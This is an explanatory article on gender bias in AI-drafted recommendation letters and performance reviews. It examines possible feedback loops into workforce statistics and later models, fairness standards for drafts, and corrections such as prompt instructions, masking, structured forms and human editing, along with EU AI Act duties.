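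Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, and they generally received higher qualification ratings. Yet five of the seven models offered women less money on average. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, and the widest gap, for one model and prompt in consulting, was 11 cents. Each model answered so many requests (roughly 180,000 in most cases) that even small gaps can be statistically significant. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcorrect when a question looks likely to expose bias, and a yes-or-no hiring decision may trigger this more readily than a salary figure.

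These models are old, and the study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, but VoxDev reports the same preference for women in leading models.

Such a preference might offset weaker wording in a woman's letter, but these experiments can't show whether it does. The researchers changed only the name on the document, which is the comparison between sets A and B in Bohren and colleagues' design. They didn't give the models one letter written for a man and another written for a woman. The preliminary check in *It's How You Ask*, where GPT-4 judged its own drafts, gives only a hint that models also respond to style.

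Even if the two biases cancelled out on average, they would not do so for every applicant. A woman with a strong letter from a careful supervisor would gain from the model's preference, while a woman with an unedited draft might have no net advantage. The balance would also change if an employer took the common precaution of removing names and pronouns before the model read the applications. The model could no longer favour women by name, but any gendered wording would still be in the letters.

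## How drafted documents could affect occupational statistics and later models

A slightly weaker letter can keep an applicant from getting a job, but one hiring decision barely changes an occupation's gender balance. The harm could be much larger if women face the same disadvantage at every promotion, or if today's decisions change what later models learn. Critics of AI drafting fear a feedback loop in which a model's output changes the world, or the text about it, and later models learn from the result.

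If a model drafts a letter that praises a woman's helpfulness and her supervisor sends it, the employer may hire a man instead. After many such decisions, fewer women would hold the job, so fewer would appear in the employment statistics, staff pages and news reports about it. A later model trained on this material would associate the job more strongly with men and write even weaker drafts for women.

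| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drafts describe women and men differently | Experiments on models up to 2024; mostly null results for GPT-5 |
| Writers leave the wording in | Experiments with deliberately slanted assistants; none with supervisors |
| Readers make different decisions | One experiment with hiring managers |
| Women's share of the job falls | None, only simulations |
| Public text about the job changes | Correlations only |
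| The next model's associations change | Retraining experiments with model-written biographies |

Nobody has followed the loop all the way round, or measured whether AI drafts have changed the share of women in any job.

### Two routes to the next model

AI-drafted letters and performance reviews probably seldom become training text directly. Most letters and reviews stay in the files of employers and universities, so a company that gathers training text from the web would struggle to find a large collection of them, as Wan and Chang did. However, some AI-drafted praise becomes public, for example in staff biographies and award announcements, and a provider that trained on its users' chats would have the drafts themselves.

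A recommendation letter that only a hiring committee reads can still influence later models indirectly, if it changes who gets the job. The web contains far more text about surgeons than letters recommending them, and the share of surgeons who are women affects how often that text uses "she".

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests the direct route by retraining models on model-written biographies over several rounds. For each profession, it measures how much less likely biographies of one gender are than those of the other, according to the model. In the table, positive numbers mean that biographies of women are less likely, and negative numbers mean that biographies of men are less likely.

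| Profession | Starting model | Round 0 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | −0.467 | −2.025 | −2.345 |
| Dietitian | −0.119 | −0.501 | −0.570 |
| Chiropractor | +0.152 | +0.421 | +0.486 |
| Comedian | +0.057 | +0.101 | +0.187 |
| Architect | +0.033 | +0.018 | −0.002 |
| Dentist | +0.085 | −0.038 | −0.029 |

Most of the change came before round 1. Over the next five rounds, the gaps for fashion models, dietitians and chiropractors grew by about 15%, while the small gaps for architects and dentists shrank. When the language models received examples in the prompt instead of being retrained, the gap for fashion models hardly changed. Retraining on model-written text can therefore strengthen an association, but slowly and not in every profession. Real training data would also contain much other text, which should weaken the effect.

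### Small penalties over several promotions

Suppose equal numbers of women and men join a company, and women's chance of each promotion is 3% lower than men's. If 10% of men get each promotion, 9.7% of women do. After five promotions:

women's share = 0.97⁵ ÷ (1 + 0.97⁵) = 0.859 ÷ 1.859 = 46.2%

The 3% is an assumption, but it is close to the loss of about 2% that GPT-5's letters might cause if letters alone decided who advanced. The corresponding estimate for some of ChatGPT's 2023 letters is 18%, which would leave women with 27% of the top jobs after five promotions. The 2% and 18% estimates are both probably too high.

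The best-known simulation of this process is *Male-Female Differences* (1996), by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich. They gave men a small advantage in performance ratings in an imaginary company with eight levels, then repeatedly promoted the people with the highest ratings. This led to a large shortage of women at the top. Annual performance reviews fit this design better than recommendation letters because managers write reviews throughout an employee's career.

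In these simulations, bias is the percentage of the variation in ratings that gender explains. Even a bias of 1% corresponds to a gap of about 0.20 standard deviations between men's and women's average ratings, and 5% corresponds to about 0.46. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's 2023 letters on ratings, 0.11 standard deviations, would be a bias of about 0.3%.

Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, tested rating biases of 1% and 5% in companies of three sizes, the largest with 27,531 managers on seven levels. Women did worse in larger companies, where reaching the top takes more rounds of competition. But even a 5% bias did not reduce women's share of upper-level jobs to the 17% that the researchers wanted to explain.

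The bias had a much larger effect when combined with another obstacle. When the simulation also separated "line" jobs, which run the main business and lead to the top, from "staff" jobs in support functions, women's share of chief executives fell to between 5% and 10%, compared with 25% to 30% under the separation alone. A small bias from AI drafts could therefore matter most in companies where women already face other barriers.

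Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the large shortage of women at the top appears only if the company goes through decades of typical promotion cycles, the average gap in ratings stays the same throughout, and people leave at random at a low, constant rate. The bias had less effect when departures depended more on performance. The researchers suggest that developing and recognising high performers might increase women's representation at the top more than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations would.

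The gender gap in AI drafts is unlikely to stay constant, because developers replace their models every few months and the gap has differed in direction between prompts. If women had a 3% penalty at three of the five promotions and a 3% advantage at the other two, they would hold 49.2% of top positions. A lasting shortage of women at the top would occur only if successive models were biased in the same direction.

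Theoretical work also links biased ratings to a shortage of women. *From bias to exclusion* (Martell, Emrich and Robison-Cox, 2012) explains how biased performance assessments could lead to gender segregation across an organisation. But neither a theory nor a simulation can establish that AI drafts have had this effect.

### How a classifier can compound an imbalance

A fixed penalty accumulates, but a feedback loop requires a penalty that grows as women's share of an occupation falls. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found this kind of relationship in software that guesses people's occupations. They trained classifiers on 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations, after removing the sentence that stated the person's occupation.

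In the test set, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women's share of the correctly identified surgeons was therefore lower:

new share = old share × rate for women ÷ rate for everyone = 14.6% × 54.5 ÷ 68.6 = 11.6%

If a recruiter used the classifier to find surgeons, women would make up a smaller share of the list than of the profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding the imbalance, and they prove that it happens whenever the classifier is less likely to correctly identify the occupation of people from the under-represented gender.

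The classifiers tended to recognise women less often in jobs with few women, and men less often in jobs with few men. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and how much more often the classifiers recognised women than men in it was between 0.82 and 0.86. It was still 0.71 to 0.74 after the researchers deleted first names and gendered pronouns, so other wording in the biographies must have carried information about gender.

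De-Arteaga and colleagues then simulated ten rounds in which the people the classifier identified correctly became the candidates for the next round. The under-represented gender's share kept falling. If the original rates for surgeons held, women would make up 9.2% of the remaining surgeons after two rounds and about 1% after ten.

This model of a profession is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone the classifier misses leaves and nobody new joins. It also uses differences between occupations to predict how one occupation would change as its gender balance shifted. The classifiers were much simpler than current language models, and their task was to recognise surgeons rather than choose whom to hire. The study supports the idea that software can worsen an existing imbalance, but it doesn't show how strongly AI-drafted letters would do so.

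### From the workforce to text, and from text to models

The indirect route also requires public text to follow changes in the workforce. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Census data, however, show no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce.

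Language models had learned the same association between men and old age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more closely associated with men were also more closely associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other models showed similar patterns.

These results weaken the case for the indirect route, at least for age. Text and images show an age gap that doesn't exist in the workforce, so they don't simply reflect it. Across industries, the age gap in Google images correlated at only 0.13 with the gap in the census. Models can therefore learn a false association without any change in who holds which job, and a real change in the workforce may have little effect on what they learn. Public text may follow women's share of a job more closely than their age, because an article about a surgeon usually contains "he" or "she" but often leaves out the surgeon's age.

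Online content can also affect people's beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various jobs. Some first searched Google for a picture of someone in the job, while others searched for unrelated objects, such as an apple. In the group that searched for objects, people who thought a job was mostly female gave estimates 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. The corresponding gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who chose a picture of a woman or a man. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so their existing beliefs may explain some of this difference.

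In June 2024, the researchers then used GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for 32 names in 54 occupations. The prompts gave only the name and the occupation. On average, the model made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When it scored the résumés, it tended to favour older applicants, and more so if they were men.

Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* uses the phrase "self-fulfilling loop" for a case in which a model scored a person it had invented. That loop is inside a single system. It would affect a real applicant only if she submitted the invented details and an employer used a similar model to score them.

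The disadvantage also varied among women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The effect of age itself seems small. If the published coefficient is in points per year, being 1.6 years younger would lower an applicant's score by less than a tenth of a point out of 100.

In a commentary summarised by Nature Asia, Ana Macanovic argues that AI models actively reproduce skewed perceptions of age and gender and don't merely inherit them. Reproducing a distortion is enough to sustain it, but it grows only if each round makes it larger. The model's gender gap in age, 1.6 years, is larger than the workforce's, which is roughly zero, but smaller than the gaps in some online sources. Female celebrities were 3.3 years younger than male ones in Wikipedia pictures and 6.5 years younger on the film site IMDb. Celebrities are not ordinary job applicants, so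 this comparison is only a hint that the model may have weakened the distortion.

### When the loop dies out and when it runs away

The promotion example can be turned into a simple feedback loop. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let *d* be women's penalty at each promotion and *w* their share of the top jobs after five promotions:

*w* = (1 − *d*)⁵ ÷ (1 + (1 − *d*)⁵)

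The next generation of models learns from a workforce with fewer women at the top, so the penalty grows with the shortfall:

next *d* = 0.03 + 0.2 × (0.5 − *w*)

| Round | Penalty at each promotion | Women's share at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 3.76% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 3.96% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 4.01% | 44.9% |
| Final level | 4.02% | 44.9% |

The loop makes the shortage worse, but it soon settles near a penalty of 4% and a share of 45%. Close to equality, each additional percentage point of penalty lowers women's share by about 1.25 points, and each point of shortfall adds 0.2 points to the penalty. An increase in the penalty therefore comes back a quarter as large in the next round (1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25). These shrinking increases add up to a limit:

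final penalty ≈ 3% ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 4%

The outcome depends mainly on how strongly the penalty responds to the shortfall.

| Penalty added per point of shortfall | Increase returned each round | Final penalty | Women's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4.0% | 44.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 8.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 50% | 3.0% |

The threshold is a response of about 0.8, at which an increase in the penalty leads to a further increase of the same size (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Above it, each increase is larger than the last, until almost no women remain.

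The threshold also determines whether women's shortfall disappears once developers remove the original 3% bias. With a response of 0.2, the shortfall shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.3 after one round and 0.3 after two. With a response of 1.0, it still grows, to 6.5 points and then 8.3. Correcting the drafts is enough in the first case, but in the second, employers would also have to correct the imbalance itself.

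No one has measured this response for AI drafts. As a rough comparison, the classifier in *Bias in Bios* recognised female surgeons 23% less often than male ones, in a profession where women were 35 percentage points short of half. If the shortfall caused this entire penalty, the response would be about 0.66 (23 divided by 35), close to the threshold for five promotions. For a single decision, it would return only about a sixth of each increase. But this estimate is based on one occupation and one old classifier, and on recognition rather than hiring.

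The loop settles partly because equal numbers of women and men enter in every round. If the people who reached the top in one round were the only candidates for the next, a constant 3% penalty would reduce women's share to 18% after ten rounds. Real professions fall between these extremes because new people keep entering, but fewer women may choose a profession where they see few women succeed.

### What works against the loop

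One counterweight is post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3, a fully open family of models, to write a story about an imaginary person with a given occupation and education. When the prompt didn't state the person's gender, every stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would choose a woman.

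The models ended up choosing women at higher rates than those in American labour statistics, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. A shortage of women in the training text therefore doesn't have to carry over to the finished model. But a feedback loop would harm women most in those male-dominated occupations. Choosing women for stories more often also doesn't mean that the models describe them as leaders. When the models chose the gender themselves, post-training affected stories about women and men in similar ways, so it might not narrow differences in how the two are described.

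In Stanford University's summary of the study of age (2025), the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering. For example, a filter that balanced the number of men and women in a model's output would miss the age gap between them.

Women's share of an occupation depends on many other things, including who studies the subject, who applies, working hours and childcare, and these can easily outweigh a small change in the wording of letters. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite contrary research showing that hiring across industries increasingly favours women, and that gender stereotypes in text have declined over the last century.

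People wrote biased letters and learned from biased texts long before language models existed, so a human version of this loop should already have been running. If it was strong enough to keep amplifying bias, other forces must have overcome it in the occupations where women's share has risen. This offers some reassurance about AI drafts but no guarantee, because if thousands of employers use the same model, the errors in their drafts will be more alike than those of thousands of separate letter writers, and less likely to cancel out.

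The workforce also changes slowly. *The Effect of Demographic Inertia on Increasing the Percent of Women* (2024) cites a study of American state agencies in which women's share of agency heads rose from 3% in 1964 to 26% in 2004, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. If 5% of an occupation's workers left each year, and women's share of their replacements dropped from 50% to 45%, women would still make up 49.8% of the occupation after one year and 48.9% after five. Their share would take about 14 years to fall to 47.5%.

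Developers will release many models in that time, so any one model's effect on the workforce would influence its immediate successors only very weakly. But when turnover is slow, a shortage that took decades to build up would take about as long to reverse. Meldgin and colleagues also found that bias accumulates more when fewer people leave.

### What data would detect the loop

Women's share of an occupation can fall for many reasons, and so can a model's tendency to associate women with that occupation. To detect a feedback loop in which drafted documents affect occupational statistics and later models, researchers would need dated measurements of each step, including records of which documents a model helped to write.

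Employers would have to keep their drafts for researchers to see how much of the gender gap in wording survived editing and whether the gap changed when an employer switched to a new model. The same dataset would have to include applicants' outcomes so that researchers could connect the wording to the decisions.

Researchers could measure the effect on jobs by comparing employers that adopted drafting tools at different times. They should look at new hires and promotions, since women's share of the whole workforce changes too slowly. If the tools lowered women's chances at one hiring decision by 3%, women's share of hires would fall only from 50% to 49.2%. Detecting this reliably would take nearly 70,000 hires with the tool and as many without it. National employment records could provide that many, but most companies could not.

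Dated web archives could show whether biographies and news reports about an occupation mentioned fewer women after hiring in that occupation changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues built their dataset from pages that one such archive, Common Crawl, collected between 2014 and 2018. Those pages predate ChatGPT, so repeating the work with newer pages would give a useful comparison.

The effect on models is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could train two copies of an open model such as OLMo 3 on text that differed only in the share of women it showed in certain occupations, then apply the same post-training to both. Each copy would write letters for men and women with identical records. If a realistic change in women's share made no difference to the letters, drafted documents would not affect later models' letters by changing occupational statistics.

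If AI drafts were causing the loop, women's share of hires should fall first where employers rely on letters and adopted drafting tools early, and public text should change later. A fall of the same size in occupations that rarely use letters would suggest another cause. If models' associations grew stronger while women's share stayed the same, the more likely explanation would be that developers were training the models on more model-written text.

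## What a fair draft is and which corrections bring one closer

Correcting a biased draft requires deciding what a fair one is. Research on letters contains at least five standards of fairness, mostly unstated, and a correction that meets one can violate another.

An invented example makes the conflicts easier to see. Anna has spent two years in a laboratory. She wrote analysis software that the whole group now uses, published one paper as first author and trained four new students without being asked. Her supervisor thinks she is excellent at finishing projects but needs prompting to start them. Mark has the same record, and the supervisor thinks the same of him.

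### Five standards for one record

The simplest standard is that the draft should be the same whatever the name. Mao and colleagues expect an unbiased model to describe applicants "based on content alone". Readers learn nothing about Anna's work from her gender, so it shouldn't affect how the draft describes that work. Paired prompts can test this directly. Since a model rarely writes the same letter twice, in practice any given phrase should be equally likely in Anna's draft and in Mark's. A model could meet this standard and still write bad letters, for example by leaving the software out of both or inventing the same prize for both students.

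Others compare the average wording across groups. Women as a group lose out if the letters a committee reads describe them differently from men. An employer can check this on letters its staff have already sent, and the check would also catch gaps that arise because supervisors gave the model fuller notes about men. But the groups can have different records. Suppose the supervisor writes 15-sentence letters for ten women and ten men, and includes two sentences about training newcomers for each student who did it. If eight of the women and four of the men trained newcomers, the women's letters average 1.6 such sentences and the men's 0.8. If a classifier labels these sentences communal and the letters are otherwise similar, the gap is 5.3 percentage points. Wan and Chang found gaps of 4.7 to 5.4 points in model-written letters, so a set of accurate letters could look just as biased. To equalise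 the averages, the supervisor would have to leave out some of the women's teaching or invent some for the men.

A third approach is to give everyone strong agentic wording. Wan and Chang's method, Mitigation via Selective Rewrite, uses their agency classifier to find the communal sentences in a draft and then revises them. Nobody has to decide how much bias a draft contains, and no candidate's letter becomes weaker. Wan and Chang report that the method reduces bias more reliably than instructions in the prompt. However, their benchmark scores the revised text with the same classifier that picked the sentences to revise, so some of the measured improvement comes from using it twice. The larger problem is that praise only helps a reader if some candidates don't get it. If every letter describes a leader, committees will learn to ignore the word. It's also uncertain how much candidates would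 gain, since agentic wording made no significant difference to the professors' ratings in Madera and colleagues' 2009 study.

Fidelity is a stricter requirement, under which a draft should contain only what the record supports and the writer believes. The reader of a recommendation letter relies on what the supervisor has seen and honestly thinks. Fidelity rules out hallucinated content, and a supervisor can check a single letter for it without statistics. But the writer's judgement may be biased, as it was when psychologists raised more doubts about a CV that carried a woman's name. If Anna's supervisor would have called the same habits "careful" in a man, a faithful draft passes the bias on.

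The last standard is to value communal traits more instead of removing them. Training newcomers is useful work, and a hospital has good reasons to want compassionate doctors, so a letter that leaves these things out gives the employer a worse picture of the candidate. On this view, the committee's scoring needs correcting, but Anna's supervisor can't change it. The professors in the 2009 study gave lower ratings to more communal letters, so until committees change, Anna may be rated lower because her supervisor followed a principle she never agreed to.

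| Standard | What Anna's draft would contain |
|---|---|
| Same draft whatever the name | Anything, as long as Mark's draft is equally likely to contain it |
| Equal average wording | Less about training, if the supervisor's other female students did a lot of it |
| Strong agentic wording for everyone | The software, the paper and "took charge of training"; nothing about prompting |
| Fidelity to the record and the writer | The software, the paper, the training and the need for prompting |
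| Valuing communal traits | The training near the top, with what the group gained from it |

The standards differ most on Anna's need for prompting. A faithful letter mentions it if the supervisor thinks it matters, while an agentic rewrite would remove it, so the next employer would have to discover it themselves.

Fidelity arguably comes first, because the supervisor signs the letter and vouches for it. But a model could write only true statements and still open Anna's letter with her teaching and Mark's with his software. The same-draft standard catches that difference. Fidelity therefore works well as a rule for each letter, and the same-draft standard as a test of the tool. Unequal averages are a good reason to investigate, but equalizing them is a poor goal.

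### Telling the model to be fair

The cheapest correction is an extra sentence in the prompt. Wan and Chang repeated their experiment with an instruction to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". Their bias score is the variance across groups of the agentic percentage minus the communal one. With two groups, that is half the squared gap between them. For ChatGPT's letters, the published averages give:

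before: (15.85 − 6.52)² ÷ 2 = 43.5

after: (6.27 − 3.95)² ÷ 2 = 2.7

The published scores are 43.56 and 3.15, and the small discrepancies probably come from averaging three runs. The 93% drop overstates the improvement because of the squaring. The instruction cut men's lead in agentic sentences by three quarters, from 4.7 percentage points to 1.2. It did this by weakening the men's letters, whose agentic share dropped from 57.9% to 53.1%. The women's letters didn't get stronger, and their agentic share also fell slightly, from 53.3% to 52.0%.

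For the same letters, the race score rose from 8.02 to 51.36, almost entirely because the agentic share for Asian people fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. The shares for white, Black and Hispanic people ended up between 54.1% and 54.4%.

The average gender gap is small, but the gaps within the racial groups are larger. In the table, a negative lead means women's letters were more agentic.

| ChatGPT's letters | Men, after | Women, after | Men's lead before | Men's lead after |
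|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.1% | 54.5% | 4.8 points | −0.4 points |
| Black | 56.2% | 52.7% | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Hispanic | 52.1% | 56.1% | 4.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Asian | 50.2% | 44.6% | 4.8 points | 5.6 points |

The gaps for Hispanic and Asian people are in opposite directions and partly cancel out. An employer who checked only the gender score would conclude that the instruction had worked, even though letters for Asian women had lost eight points, or more than one agentic sentence in 15.

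Wan and Chang call it overshooting when the instruction reverses a bias instead of removing it. In ChatGPT's reviews of white professors, men led by 2.8 points before the instruction, and women led by 8.4 points after it. Because the score squares the gap, a lead for men and an equal lead for women get the same score. The instruction can also amplify a bias. In ChatGPT's biographies of Black people, men's lead grew from 1.7 points to 9.3.

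The other two models responded differently. Mistral's overall score for letters, which averages its scores for gender, race and the combination of the two, rose from 37.53 to 66.91. Much of the increase came from race, as letters for white and Asian people became about six to seven points more agentic, compared with about three points for Black and Hispanic people. Men's lead over women grew only from 5.4 to 5.9 points. Llama 3's overall score fell from 40.39 to 29.11. Its letters became more agentic for everyone, and women's reached 64.5%, above the 60.2% for men's before the instruction. Someone who wants strong wording for everyone would welcome this result, but the prompts contained no achievements, so someone who cares about fidelity would question the added descriptions of leadership.

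One likely reason for the erratic results is that the instruction describes a set of letters, while the model writes one letter at a time. It has no letter for a comparable man to show which way to adjust. The instruction also mentions gender and race, which may make the model more sensitive to them. Gao and Kreiss found that merely mentioning gender shifted the pronouns models used.

Instructions have also worked poorly in other tasks. Gerszberg and colleagues tried two small changes to the prompt in their hiring experiment, and neither was effective. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet chose references for research papers after being told not to guess gender from names and to treat all authors neutrally. The instruction reduced the bias only slightly, and the change wasn't statistically significant. When women had written most of the available papers, the instruction increased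 the models' preference for the majority gender. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but an employer shouldn't assume so without a test.

An instruction about a single draft may work better than one about fairness between groups. Hossain and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to suggest careers based only on the person's demonstrated experience and skills, and the agency gap in its career plans was a non-significant 1.9 points. But they also supplied a full biography and did not test the model without any instruction, so the result may be due to the biography.

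### Asking for a less biased rewrite

A manager may already have written a review and want help removing the bias from it. Textio's *ChatGPT rewrites feedback*, a company blog post from the same series as its 2023 test of reviews, reports that when ChatGPT was used this way on a large number of comments, it mostly made them more formal. In one example, "standoffish" became "a distant demeanor", and the contractions disappeared. The rewritten version still criticised the employee, Damien, for not joining team social events, which were not part of his job, and it still gave no examples he could act on. Its longer sentences also made it harder to follow.

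ChatGPT rarely removed comments about personality. When it did, it seemed more likely to keep negative comments and remove positive ones for people with conventionally female names. Textio doesn't give the exact counts or any significance tests, but if this result is reliable, asking ChatGPT for less bias would leave women with harsher reviews.

Whether ChatGPT should have deleted the remark about Damien depends on the standard for a fair draft. The manager evidently believed the remark, so a faithful editor might keep it and ask what it had to do with Damien's work. The lack of examples is a clearer failure, but rewriting can't fix it, because ChatGPT knew nothing else about Damien's year and would have had to make them up. The more formal version may even do some harm, because a personal dislike expressed in official language can look like a considered judgement.

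### Removing the words that reveal gender

Another idea is to take gender out of the letter before anyone reads it. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,992 letters, apparently written by people, to an American residency programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with placeholders and changed all explicitly male words to their female counterparts, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother". They then trained three language models to guess the applicant's gender from the altered text.

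The abstract reports that prediction remains better than chance, with an accuracy of up to 68%. But 6,205 of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would be right 69% of the time. The 68% figure also doesn't appear in the detailed results, which give accuracies of 61% to 63% for the three models.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is so much larger. Alexander and colleagues therefore put more weight on the macro F1 score, which gives women and men equal importance. For each gender, precision is the share of the model's guesses of that gender that are right, and recall is the share of that gender's letters that it finds:

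F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The first two rows of the table are baselines calculated from the mix of letters.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "male" | 69.0% | 0.41 |
| Guessing at random, "male" 69% of the time | 57.2% | 0.50 |
| DistilBERT | 63.3% | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa | 61.0% | 0.553 |
| Llama 2 | 61.2% | 0.561 |

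The claim holds up on this measure, because all three models scored above 0.50, which is about the best that random guessing can do. DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters as female and 26% of the men's, a difference that chance would rarely produce in a test set of about 900 letters. But the signal is weak, since DistilBERT would have been right only about 57% of the time if half of the letters had been for women.

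Even this may overstate how much the style of a letter reveals. Residency applicants usually submit several letters, and Alexander and colleagues describe splitting the letters randomly into training and test sets but don't mention keeping each applicant's letters in the same set. A model could then match a research project in a test letter to the gender label on a training letter about the same applicant. Some of the clues also come from applicants' lives rather than writers' attitudes. "Military" and "combat" pointed to men, probably because more of the male applicants had served.

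The researchers next masked the words that most revealed gender, up to ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives for each gender, and trained the models again. They tried two lists, one of the words that most influenced the models' guesses and one of the words most typical of one gender's letters. DistilBERT's macro F1 fell only to 0.550 with the first list and 0.563 with the second. Llama 2's fell much further, to about 0.41. But with the first list, its accuracy was 69.0% and its average recall exactly 50%, the same scores a program would get by always guessing "male". The retrained model had probably stopped distinguishing between letters, so its result is weak evidence about the words.

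Masking these words could also hide a woman's strengths. "Research" and "leadership" were on the second list because they were slightly more typical of the women's letters. Removing them would make the letters more alike by hiding two of the things a woman would most want a committee to see. Masking also leaves broken sentences, so Alexander and colleagues consider it better suited to letters that software will read. Their more basic objection is that such methods treat a candidate's identity as something to switch off and may hide important experience. They suggest using the technique to alert reviewers to gendered language, alongside changes in who does the reviewing.

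### Better facts and hidden names

Hiding gender from the drafting model is easier than removing it from a finished letter. A supervisor could ask for a letter about "the applicant", with no name or pronouns, and add them afterwards. The model might still infer gender from the notes, but Alexander and colleagues' results suggest that the clues would usually be weak. Three models trained to detect gender in full letters did little better than guessing, and a page of notes contains less information. Current models may be better at it, and a detail such as a women's football team would reveal the applicant's gender, so the supervisor should check the notes for such details first.

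The supervisor can also request one letter for Anna and another from the same notes with a man's name, then compare them. A single pair is almost useless for measuring bias, since reliably detecting a gap like the one in ChatGPT's 2023 letters takes roughly 110 pairs. An employer could run that larger test once for each tool and repeat it when the model changes. For an individual supervisor, the second draft is more useful for finding ways to improve the first. If it opens with the software and Anna's draft mentions it in the last paragraph, the supervisor can consider which order Anna deserves.

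None of the main letter experiments tested either method, but both follow directly from the same-draft standard. Hiding the name should make the model meet that standard almost automatically, but it can't correct for a supervisor who writes warmer notes about women.

Supplying specific achievements has somewhat better support. Men's lead in agentic sentences was about half as large in letters based on full biographies as in letters based on a bare description, although the two sets also differed in other ways. Specific facts also make invented claims easier to spot, and they give the model a record to be faithful to, which an instruction about bias can't do. Anna's notes should say who uses the software and what the four students can now do. If a supervisor gives that much detail for Mark but writes only "very helpful in the lab" for Anna, even a neutral model will produce unequal letters.

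### Structured forms

A form makes such omissions harder. Its questions might cover how the writer knows the candidate, which two achievements matter most, what evidence supports each, and how the candidate compares with a named group of peers. American emergency medicine programmes use a similar standardised letter. Mao and colleagues recommend standard templates for AI-assisted letters but did not test any.

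Indirect evidence suggests that forms would help. Trix and Psenka found that letters for women more often lacked a basic element, such as an evaluation of the applicant's record, and a form that requires every element would close that gap. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* found no broad gender difference in German résumés written by models, and résumés, like forms, consist mostly of facts under fixed headings.

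Forms can't remove a bias in the writer's opinion. If the supervisor ranks Anna below Mark for no good reason, a box marked "top 10%" records the unfairness more precisely than a paragraph would. A number may also influence a committee more than a lukewarm adjective. If a model fills in a free-text box on the form, all the earlier questions about wording apply there too.

### Human editing

Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that involving a person isn't a sufficient safeguard, though most advice on AI drafts ends with a person checking them. In the experiment, 123 students wrote career plans with no AI, a neutral assistant, or an assistant secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes. All of them wrote the final text themselves.

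| Share of agentic sentences | Plans for men | Plans for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 points |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 points |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 points |

The biased model's own plans had a gap of 34.3 points, so the students' plans contained less of the bias, but still a lot. None of the 42 students who used this assistant reported unusual suggestions. But they had no reason to look for bias, and a supervisor with a checklist might do better. The bias was also far stronger than anything in ordinary drafts, where a smaller gap would be harder to notice but would do less damage.

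Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping, because students with a neutral assistant suggested a job that matched the gender stereotype in 39% of plans, compared with 45% without AI. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.66). With about 20 plans in each cell, so could the narrowing of the agency gap from 11.7 to 3.2 points. The gap narrowed mainly because students described the men as less agentic, while their descriptions of the women hardly changed.

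Software could support the human check. Mao and colleagues suggest running drafts through a word-counting program or having a language model review them. But word counts vary too much to judge a single letter. GPT-5's letters for Eric contained 6.5 agentic words on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so finding five in Anna's draft would be unremarkable. A program that highlights each claim and prompts the supervisor for evidence would be more useful, because it checks the draft against what the supervisor knows about Anna. The supervisor should remove any claim they can't support, even if it is a compliment.

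### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats some of these tools as high-risk, a category that includes AI systems intended for recruitment, for decisions about promotion or dismissal, and for monitoring or evaluating workers' performance. Providers of these systems must examine the training data for bias, manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight and tell workers before using the system on them. The Act doesn't define fair wording, so an employer that complies still has to choose a standard.

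These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

A product that scores employees or recommends promotions is clearly high-risk. A general chatbot is harder to classify because its category depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. The Act also exempts some systems that only improve work a person has already finished, unless they profile people. Using AI to polish a finished review may therefore fall outside the rules, while a tool sold for drafting reviews from an employee's records probably falls within them.
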